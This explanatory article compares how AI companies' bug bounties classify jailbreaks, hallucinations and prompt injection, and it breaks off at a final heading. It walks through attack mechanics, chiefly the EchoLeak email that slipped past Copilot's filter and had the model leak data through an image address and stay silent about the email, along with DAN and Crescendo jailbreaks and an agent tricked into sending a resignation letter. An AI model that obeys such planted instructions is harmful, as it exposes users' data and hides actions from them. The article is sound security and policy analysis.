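# What counts as a security vulnerability in AI bug bounties, and what counts as model behavior

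## How bug bounties define a vulnerability, and why language models strain the definition

A bug bounty is a program that pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in a company's products under published rules. The company pays if its staff can confirm the flaw and agree that it qualifies. Meta has run a bug bounty since 2011. Between 2023 and 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all accepted reports about their generative AI products through such programs. Most of these products are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive.

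AI products fail in ways that older software did not. A chatbot may invent a fact, write something that its maker's policy forbids, or reveal one person's private email to another. A company that pays for reports of vulnerabilities has to decide which of these failures count. Companies have made different decisions, and some have changed their rules.

The decision about what counts as a vulnerability matters because most reports earn nothing. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports that year and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. One of the main reasons Meta gives for closing a report is that it describes an ordinary software bug that doesn't put anyone's security or privacy at risk.

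### What scope decides

A bug bounty program's scope is the part of its rules that lists which products and kinds of finding can earn a reward. Scope also affects how soon anyone looks at a report. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and to act promptly on any flaw it confirms. Reports that Claude produces forbidden or false content go to a separate email address, for which Anthropic sets no deadline.

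Scope also matters legally. Probing someone else's computer system without permission can break the law, whatever the researcher's motives. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Meta also promises that if a third party sues such a researcher, it will make known that it had authorized the work. These promises need clear limits. In *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*, Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties for other companies, advises program owners to publish an exhaustive list of what is in scope. A researcher who tests something not on the list may lose both the legal protection and the reward.

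In a vulnerability disclosure program, a company opens a channel for reports and promises a response and legal protection but, unlike in a bounty, usually no money. HackerOne, another host of such programs, compares this in *VDP vs BBP* to the public-safety slogan "see something, say something". Because the company doesn't pay for each finding, it can afford to cover more of its products. However, HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* adds that unpaid programs typically attract less attention from skilled researchers. Anthropic ran both kinds of program until May 2026, when it closed its disclosure program to new reports and directed everyone to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

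Many AI companies have neither a bug bounty nor a disclosure program. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 firms from the product lists of the market analyst Gartner in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure program, and 36% had no public reporting channel. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Of those that did, 67% offered a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the other policies.

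### The conventional definition

Computer security already had a definition of a vulnerability when these companies began to write rules for AI. OpenAI (2025) uses it in its policy on CVE identifiers, the reference numbers in a public catalogue of known flaws. The policy covers technical flaws that "could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that the system keeps working for those who depend on it. The policy excludes what OpenAI calls model safety issues, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

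A breach of this sort involves a trust boundary, the line between parties or components with different permissions. A visitor to an online shop may look at the catalogue but not at other customers' addresses. In an SQL injection, an attack that dates from the 1990s, the visitor types a database command into a form on the shop's website. The database should treat the text as something to look up, but it runs the command instead, which lets the visitor cross the boundary and read the whole customer file.

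Such a case is easy to judge. Nobody disputes that the database should have treated the visitor's input as text. The attack works every time on the same version of the software, so the shop's staff can reproduce it. Programmers also know a complete fix, the parameterized query, which keeps the database from ever running a visitor's input as a command.

Vendors have little trouble classifying AI flaws that fit this pattern. Piao and colleagues counted nine mentions of unauthorized data access as in scope and none as out of scope. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content, were listed as in scope three times and out of scope eight times, and hallucinations once and six times. The counts are small because so few vendors mention AI at all, but vendors that do clearly tend to include unauthorized data access and exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations.

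### Where language models strain it

A database has a specification, and a departure from it is an error, but no document lists the right response to every chatbot prompt. Developers train a model toward some kinds of answers and away from others, and publish policies about the worst ones, but many answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Microsoft, in a post about attacks on AI guardrails, uses the word "jailbreak" both for getting a model to talk like a pirate and for extracting detailed instructions for illegal activities. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with a spell-checker, which corrects an abusive letter as readily as any other. No one could submit that as a bug. People expect language models to prevent harm, which they never expected of spell-checkers, and the conventional definition of a vulnerability doesn't account for that expectation.

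Someone who reports a flaw in a language model may have to propose how the model should behave, as well as show that it behaved differently. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft asked researchers who reported flaws in its workplace assistant to describe "how you would expect the system to behave". Forms for ordinary software bugs often include the same question, but the reporter can usually answer it by pointing to a manual. Vendors can also reply that nothing went wrong. Piao and colleagues found seven instances in which a vendor excluded a type of AI flaw as expected model behavior.

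A language model's output also varies from one run to the next. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most products choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on another. But bounty staff rely on being able to reproduce a flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports that lack the detail needed to do so, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product.

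In OpenAI's bounty for safety risks, an attack that uses an outsider's text to take over a product acting on a user's behalf must work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Any such threshold is a compromise. An attack that works 20% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who tried it on five people would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Because attacks can work only some of the time, repairs are also hard to confirm, since an attack that fails ten times after an update may still succeed on the eleventh.

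The third difficulty is how a model takes in text, and security specialists find it the hardest to eliminate. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document under discussion all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. They predict the next token from everything that came before. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and a recruiter asks the model to score that CV, the model may follow the line as though the recruiter had written it.

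Parameterized queries restore the separation between instructions and data for databases, but David C doubts that anything will do so for language models. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. Microsoft reports that one partial defense, marking outside text as data, cut the success rate of such attacks from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection. David C says this sort of marking makes attacks harder, but warns readers to beware of any product whose sellers claim it stops prompt injection altogether. If David C is right, a flaw that lets private data cross a trust boundary can fully meet the conventional definition of a vulnerability and still not get the complete fix that normally follows a valid report.

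### Three attacks on an email assistant

Whether a model's behavior counts as a vulnerability depends largely on who is manipulating the model and who is affected. An email assistant built on a language model, for example, may read a user's messages, summarize them and draft replies.

In a jailbreak, users get the model to produce content in their own session that its maker's policy forbids. The owner of the mailbox might coax the assistant into writing threats or explaining how to commit a crime. The text appears on the owner's screen, and no one else's mail is affected. Microsoft's researchers discovered a jailbreak called Crescendo, which leads a model to forbidden content through a series of innocent-looking questions. Microsoft writes that the technique defeats content filters but does not directly threaten other users' privacy or the security of the system itself, though the company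 still changed its software in response.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override those of the product's developer. Suppose the developer has told an assistant to handle only email. The owner of the mailbox types a message that makes the model drop this restriction, then uses the assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot. The developer has lost control of the product and perhaps some money. People use the terms "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. A single message can be both, and Microsoft groups the two together as malicious prompts.

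In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them while working for the user. In Microsoft's example, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the user asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant uses the user's credentials to search the mailbox for sensitive messages, such as those about password resets, and sends their contents to the stranger. The user typed nothing unusual and may never notice.

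In a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the product, while in an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user. Google (2023) made roughly this distinction in its first published reward criteria for AI, which excluded jailbreaks in a person's own session and accepted injections that change a victim's account without the victim seeing them. OpenAI's 2023 decision to exclude jailbreaks and Microsoft's rule that someone other than the attacker must suffer the harm rest on the same distinction. This distinction does not separate harmless findings from harmful ones. A user who jailbreaks the assistant to write a convincing scam letter may ruin the person who receives it, even though nobody's data or permissions were at risk inside the product.

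Attacks are more serious when the assistant is an AI agent, a model that can use other software, called tools, to send messages, open web pages, change files or run programs over many steps with little supervision. In the worst case, David C writes, an attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever direct access to its tools would allow. One remedy, which David C cites from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. This would put the trust boundary back into the ordinary software around the model, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

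### The programs at five companies

The five companies added AI to their bounties in different ways. OpenAI (2023) started a general security bounty and three years later added a second one for safety and abuse risks. SecurityWeek reported that the second follows the rules of the first, with several additions. Microsoft (2023) began with the AI features of its Bing search engine, and the program now covers the consumer assistant Copilot. Google first extended its existing programs to AI. It then announced a dedicated program with a single set of rules in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, on October 6, 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Meta added a clause on language models to the bounty it already had.

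| Company | Program that covers AI | Launch date | Document that sets its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | April 11, 2023 | Program page on Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | March 25, 2026 | Program page on Bugcrowd, together with the security bounty's rules |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 6, 2025 | The program's rules and reward tables |
| Microsoft | Copilot Bounty Program | October 12, 2023 | Program page and Microsoft's severity and content classifications for AI systems |
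| Meta | Meta Bug Bounty | 2011; generative AI features since 2023 | Meta Bug Bounty scope page |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Bug Bounty | Public policy dated May 7, 2026 | Policy page on HackerOne |

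## OpenAI's 2023 decision to exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on April 11, 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT. Bugcrowd managed the reports and payments, and rewards ranged from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Jailbreaks were already common. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, several security researchers had recently got past ChatGPT's safeguards and had it write malicious code, among other things. OpenAI decided not to pay for jailbreaks because it could not fix them the way programmers fix ordinary bugs.

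### What the rules excluded

The bounty mainly covered the software around the model. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, listed faults in logins, permissions, payments, OpenAI's own plug-ins, and the interfaces that let other companies' software use its models. Reviewers can judge such reports quickly. Within a day of the launch, the program had credited researchers with 14 vulnerabilities, and reports received a decision in two hours on average.

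OpenAI's bug bounty rules, reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*, put "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" strictly out of scope. OpenAI's examples of safety issues included jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. They also included getting the model to say bad things to the user, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code.

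A second list covered hallucinations, such as getting the model to pretend to reveal secrets or to pretend to be a computer that runs code. These are easy to mistake for real break-ins. If someone asks ChatGPT to act as a computer terminal and then types a command that lists files, ChatGPT can produce a convincing list even though no computer has run the command and the files may not exist.

OpenAI wrote that model safety issues did not fit well in a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and addressing them often took "substantial research and a broader approach". People could report these issues through a separate form, without payment, and OpenAI's researchers would use the reports to improve the model. The company seems to have expected many people to miss this distinction, because Pringle found paragraphs in the program's description that began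 "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT."

The rules made one exception. OpenAI would pay for a problem with a prompt or response if it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". For example, a prompt that made ChatGPT display another customer's conversations would expose private data held by OpenAI, and staff could verify the output against the customer's records. The exception did not cover getting ChatGPT to write working ransomware, because the ransomware could harm other people's computers but not an OpenAI service.

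OpenAI also forbade researchers to publish the vulnerabilities they submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, objected to this in an interview with TechTarget. She said that any flaws OpenAI chose not to fix could still be dangerous, and that the public ought to know about them. Jailbreaks, too, can be dangerous whether or not a company can repair them.

### The policy on CVE identifiers

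In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 for exceptional findings in its infrastructure and products. In November 2025, it published its policy on CVE identifiers, which are public reference numbers for vulnerabilities. Under this policy, jailbreaks and hallucinations do not receive one.

OpenAI has changed its wording since 2023. It now calls the excluded findings "AI model safety vulnerabilities", though it does not assign them vulnerability numbers. It also no longer says it excludes them because they are hard to fix. Instead, the policy applies the conventional definition of a vulnerability and directs reports about model behavior to other channels.

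However, the lack of a CVE number is little indication of how seriously OpenAI takes a finding. The company generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, such as programs people install on their own computers, but not to flaws on its servers, where ChatGPT's models run. A confirmed leak of customers' conversations from those servers could therefore earn a large bounty without ever appearing in the CVE catalogue.

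### The fixability argument

OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks in 2023 is an example of the fixability argument, which holds that a failure belongs in a bounty only if it is a discrete bug that can be directly fixed. OpenAI gave the argument in two sentences. Set out in full, it might go like this:

1. A company runs a bounty in order to repair its products. OpenAI promised credit for a unique vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change", as Pringle reported.
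2. A report leads to such a change when it identifies a discrete bug, a particular fault that programmers can correct so that the attack stops working.
3. A jailbreak does not identify a fault of this kind. The model's willingness to comply is a product of its training as a whole, and changing it takes research.
4. Paying for each jailbreak would therefore buy few repairs. The reports are more useful as material for that research.

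The claim that jailbreaks are not discrete is hard to dispute. If fifty researchers reported SQL injections and a single code edit stopped them all, the reports would describe one bug, and the first person to report it would get the reward. If the researchers instead sent in fifty wordings of the same role-playing trick for a language model, nobody could tell in advance whether the prompts exploited one weakness or several. A company that paid for every wording could go on paying for paraphrases indefinitely, and one that paid only for the first would have trouble explaining to the other forty-nine researchers why their findings were not new.

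Blocking the reported prompts doesn't solve this. David C warns developers about prompt injection filters that look for known bad phrases, because "there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack." A filter that looks for known jailbreaks has the same weakness.

Retraining stops more variants of a jailbreak than a filter does, but it takes longer than correcting a line of code. Developers have to collect examples of the failure, train the model on them, and check that the new version still answers harmless questions. Some variants may still work afterward. Google is more pessimistic than OpenAI was in 2023. In a passage that Piao and colleagues quote, Google says one reason it rejects jailbreak reports is that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

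Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who both work on jailbreaks, dispute part of this. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

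The same essay also contains evidence for OpenAI's position. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in two of the four leading models tested. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. So developers can often block a particular attack, or even a family of attacks, while others still work. This protection is much better than none, but weaker than the fix a programmer can make to a database query.

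### Prompt injection has no complete fix either

Indirect prompt injection is a harder test of the argument. Like jailbreaks, it exploits how a model responds to text and has countless variants. If companies excluded whatever they could not fix completely, they would exclude this too. But OpenAI offers bounties for new prompt injection attacks that "show a realistic attack path that could result in unintended user data exposure", according to its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025).

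A month later OpenAI acknowledged that it might never eliminate such attacks. In October 2025 it had released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and read pages for the user. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent. Brave, which makes a rival browser, warned in published research that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

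OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searched for such attacks itself. It trained a language model to act as the attacker using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond. The attacking model then receives the agent's reasoning and actions and revises the instruction, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers lack this advantage because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

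In one attack found this way, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent reads a malicious email in the user's inbox, follows its instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and releasing it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. These fixes address particular weaknesses, and OpenAI expects more to turn up. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and judged it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said the nature of the attack makes it hard to guarantee that a defense will work every time. It was more hopeful about making attacks harder and more expensive, but published no figures on how much the update had reduced their success.

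Two weeks earlier, in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C had called it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated. That leaves reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. Neither source proves that a complete fix is impossible, and a different kind of model might allow one. But OpenAI was paying for prompt injection reports without expecting a complete fix.

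One possible defense of OpenAI's decision is that a prompt injection usually does its damage through a further step, such as sending an email or opening a link, which ordinary software can stop even when the hidden text has fooled the model. OpenAI's products ask users to approve certain links and confirm some sensitive actions, and they run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can change. A report of a successful attack may therefore lead to a discrete change in the product. In a jailbreak, the harmful text is itself the result. The company can try to make the model refuse, or to catch the text before it reaches the user, but there is often no later step to block.

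This difference probably makes prompt injection reports more useful to a bounty team, but OpenAI applies a different test. To earn a reward, a researcher has to show a realistic way that a user's data could be exposed, whether or not OpenAI can fix the problem with a discrete change. Much of the repair in the Atlas case was retraining, which OpenAI had considered a poor fit for a bounty in 2023.

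### What fixability explains

The fixability argument is a better guide to how OpenAI spends money on repairs than to what it regards as a vulnerability. The exception in the 2023 rules already suggested this, because it made problems with a model's output eligible if they had a security impact on one of OpenAI's services, whether or not anyone could fix the underlying behavior.

The conventional definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on whether the flaw can be fixed either. If a manufacturer stops supporting a router, a flaw that lets strangers take it over is still a vulnerability, even though no update will fix it. The owner has even more reason to know about it, because the only remedy may be to replace the router.

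How a company repairs a failure affects which department should receive the report. In what Piao and colleagues call a provocative simplification, software engineers receive conventional bug reports and data scientists receive reports about AI. Engineers can change code in response to a single report, while the people who train models may learn more from a large collection of failures than from any one. On this view, OpenAI's separate form was a reasonable way to sort reports, but that does not imply that the people who used it should have gone unpaid.

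OpenAI may also have excluded jailbreaks to limit the number of reports, though its rules did not give this as a reason. More than 500 people signed up on the bounty's first day, and anyone who could type a prompt could have submitted a jailbreak. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute warned that sorting and managing reports from bounties for bypassing AI safeguards could take a lot of work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies still broadly welcomed such programs. Their questions for further research included how to mitigate the weaknesses and rate their severity, but they did not think developers had to answer these before inviting reports.

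OpenAI has since paid for some jailbreaks in private contests on subjects such as biological risks, which suggests that it expects jailbreak reports to lead to worthwhile improvements. Its 2026 bounty for safety and abuse risks still excludes jailbreaks in general, but applies the fixability argument more narrowly. OpenAI may pay for harmful flaws outside the listed categories if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

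### How other vendors draw the line

Few other companies give OpenAI's reason. The best evidence comes from the study by Piao and colleagues, who tracked changes in 264 vendors' disclosure policies up to August 2025. They sampled vendors from Gartner lists covering nine product categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Using these lists excluded companies that merely advertise themselves as AI businesses. They counted each company once, under its most significant product.

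For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web and security.txt, a standard file where a website can state how to report flaws. They collected policies from 168 companies and found no reporting channel at the other 96. 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

The researchers divided the relevant parts of the 48 policies that mentioned AI into 422 short passages and labeled each by theme, such as a type of finding the vendor accepts or a reason for excluding one. To check that the labels did not depend on who applied them, two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

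The table gives the number of times policies placed some of the main types of finding in or out of scope.

| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (recovering a model's weights, architecture or function by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
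| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept prompt injection far more readily than jailbreaks, though neither has a complete fix. They most consistently accept types that involve a breach, such as access to someone's data, or a threat to the vendor's own property, such as the copying of a model. The numbers are small, and the prompt injection row does not separate attacks by users from attacks on users, so the table can't show how much of the difference in acceptance comes from harm to a third party.

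Eight vendors excluded AI findings because they had no demonstrable impact. Asana, which makes project management software, ruled out bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven described the behavior as expected, and five objected that researchers could not reproduce it reliably. Four accepted a low risk, including GitHub, which described this as a trade-off between security and usability. The least common stated reason, given by only two vendors including OpenAI, was that the findings could not be patched. Many policies list exclusions without explaining them, so more vendors may share OpenAI's reason without stating it.

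Piao and colleagues also grouped the vendors by their general approach. OpenAI and seven others, including Dropbox and GitHub, referred AI issues to a separate channel outside the bounty and paid nothing for them. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic were among nine "active supporters", which encouraged reports about AI and explained what qualified, though a company in this group could still exclude jailbreaks.

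The largest group, 115 vendors, had a reporting channel but had not updated their policies for AI. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs through the tool's agent. Only seven vendors explicitly refused all reports about AI.

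### Policies compared with incidents and research

To see whether policies match the harms that AI systems cause, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, researchers and users. The database held 1,130 incidents in December 2024. About 320 of them involved vendors in the study whose policies mentioned AI.

Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all mentions of companies in the incidents, and for 26% of those concerning misinformation, which its bounty excludes. Some vendors gave considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples (inputs subtly altered to make a model err), though each accounted for less than 10% of reported incidents.

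This comparison probably overstates the mismatch because the database depends heavily on news coverage. A chatbot's offensive or false answer is easy to notice and report, but a company may fix a data leak quietly, and a successful thief has good reason to avoid publicity. Because the shares reflect only failures that became public, they can't establish which failures did the most harm.

Academic security research has a similar focus to the bounties. Piao and colleagues examined 260 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Over half concerned technical attacks on models, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction.

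Policies tended to arrive late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it put the company's AI product out of scope.

Piao and colleagues find a shorter delay for attacks on language models, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They date a note on prompt injection in Asana's policy to 2020, but according to David C, the term dates only from 2022, so the note is probably later. A late policy also doesn't prove that a vendor ignored the problem, since staff may have accepted reports of AI flaws under older rules or looked for the flaws themselves.

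Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track failures such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation through dedicated reporting channels, and share the data so that outside researchers can study the harm. They do not go as far as arguing that bounties should cover these failures.

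## Microsoft's rule that someone other than the attacker must be harmed

Under Microsoft's rules for AI, whether an attack counts as a vulnerability depends on what it achieves and whom it harms. OpenAI, by contrast, excluded jailbreaks in 2023 because it could not fix them like ordinary bugs. Under Microsoft's rules, a prompt injection can qualify even if nobody knows how to stop every variant, and Microsoft may reject a jailbreak that it could quickly block.

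Microsoft published these rules in August 2023 as an addition to its severity classification, known informally as its bug bar. Its security staff use the classification to decide which reports describe vulnerabilities and how serious each one is. The company launched its first AI bounty two months later. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, said that any bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. When the host asked about the screenshots of odd chatbot answers that people were posting on social media, Paverd said that Microsoft will immediately address a prompt injection that harms other users, but that one that only makes the AI behave slightly differently may not meet the bar.

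### How Microsoft rates prompt injection

Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to insert instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The rating depends on that impact and on how much the attack requires the victim to do.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim must do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
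| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Click at least once, or interact in some other way | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Not specified | No severity rating; Microsoft treats it as a content issue |

The four levels, from highest to lowest, are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The table is a guideline, and staff also consider how easy an attack is to carry out. A content issue is a report that a model's output is harmful, false or biased, with no breach of anyone's data or permissions.

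In a post on its defenses against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) calls an injection a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as sending the user's data to the attacker or taking an action the user did not intend. Influencing the model's output is not enough, because people give a model text in order to influence its output. If someone asks Copilot to summarize a web page, the page should affect the summary. If the page also contains a hidden line telling Copilot to write in rhyme, and Copilot obeys, the injection has worked, but the user only gets a worse summary, which is not a security impact.

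Microsoft designs its defenses in the same way. It expects some injections to get past its filters and tries to prevent those from doing damage. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image in a model's answer, Microsoft blocked that route with ordinary software and then looked for similar ones. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. So although Microsoft doesn't ask whether a flaw is fixable, its rule tends to favor reports that engineers can act on.

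The original 2023 rules were broader in one respect, because misleading another person could be enough. Under the current table, the attacker also has to obtain that person's data or use that person's permissions. Microsoft announced the original rules in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* and said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response, or if someone used it to make decisions that affected them. A response that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Slipping irrelevant information into a prompt did not count either, but making the model perform a completely different task did.

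### The victim test as a procedure

The victim test is the question whether a finding harms someone other than the person who carries it out. In its Copilot bounty, Microsoft applies the test through an exclusion: it does not normally pay for an injection unless someone besides the attacker suffers a security impact. Read together with the severity table, this exclusion implies four questions:

1. Who acts? The attacker may be the person using the product or an outsider whose text the model reads.
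2. Whose data or permissions does the attack affect? If they are only the attacker's own, the finding fails.
3. What boundary does the attack cross? The attacker must be able to read or do something that the product's permissions should prevent. A change in the tone or accuracy of an answer is a content issue.
4. How much must the victim do? If the answer is nothing, the flaw is Critical. If the victim has to click, it is Important. Microsoft generally excludes attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions".

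If a user jailbreaks Copilot into explaining how to build a weapon, the user is both the attacker and the only person in the session. Copilot doesn't reveal anyone's private data or act in anyone else's name. The finding therefore doesn't meet Microsoft's requirement that someone other than the attacker be harmed, however dangerous the explanation is. Microsoft accepts such a report as a content issue through the same portal, but does not normally pay a bounty for it.

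Direct attacks can also meet this rule. For example, an attacker might type a prompt into their own session and get back part of another customer's conversation, violating that customer's privacy. Microsoft calls this input extraction and rates it Important if the stolen text is confidential.

A very similar attack fails the test if the text it targets belongs to the developer. People often try to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, such as what role to play and which subjects to avoid. Microsoft does not consider revealing a system prompt a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains, and the Copilot bounty excludes attacks that aim to leak all or part of one.

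This is another change from August 2023, when Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability and based its severity on how sensitive the text was. The present rule fits the victim test better, since a leaked system prompt usually exposes no other user. It also gives developers a reason not to rely on a model to keep its system prompt secret. A leak may still help someone plan a further attack. If the prompt contained a password, a researcher would probably have to show what the password gave access to.

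Microsoft's bounty requires harm to another user for prompt injection, but its classification also covers other kinds of harm. The company rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, for example, although the main victim is the model's owner.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the clearest example of a prompt injection that passes the test. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that developed software to protect AI applications, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This workplace assistant can search an employee's email, files and chat messages. Outsiders can't open a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees.

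*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack began with a single email. The email's instructions seemed to be addressed to the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let them through. The email also covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an unrelated question.

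Once Copilot had retrieved the email, it followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information available to it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it.

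The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, the text the model was processing at that moment. This included the conversation so far and any emails, files or chat messages that Copilot had retrieved to answer the question. The attack could select the most valuable part of that text, but it did not copy the whole mailbox at once. Aim demonstrated the attack in its own tests, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

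The four questions are easy to answer here. An outsider acted by sending an email. The data belonged to the employee and the employer. The boundary separated the organization, whose files Copilot could read, from the outsider, who had no right to see any of them. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent.

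The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who at least occasionally asks it a question during normal work. In practice, "no user interaction" means no step beyond ordinary use of the product.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale for vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or High, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both records, the attacker needed no privileges and the victim did not have to take any action.

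Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and images from outside content before Copilot processes it. Such changes close the route by which the data left, but Copilot could still treat outside text as an instruction.

On June 11, 2025, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft issued the notice only for transparency. OpenAI, by contrast, does not generally assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. A year earlier, Paverd had said the industry was still working out which AI flaws should get a CVE number.

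### How much a click should matter

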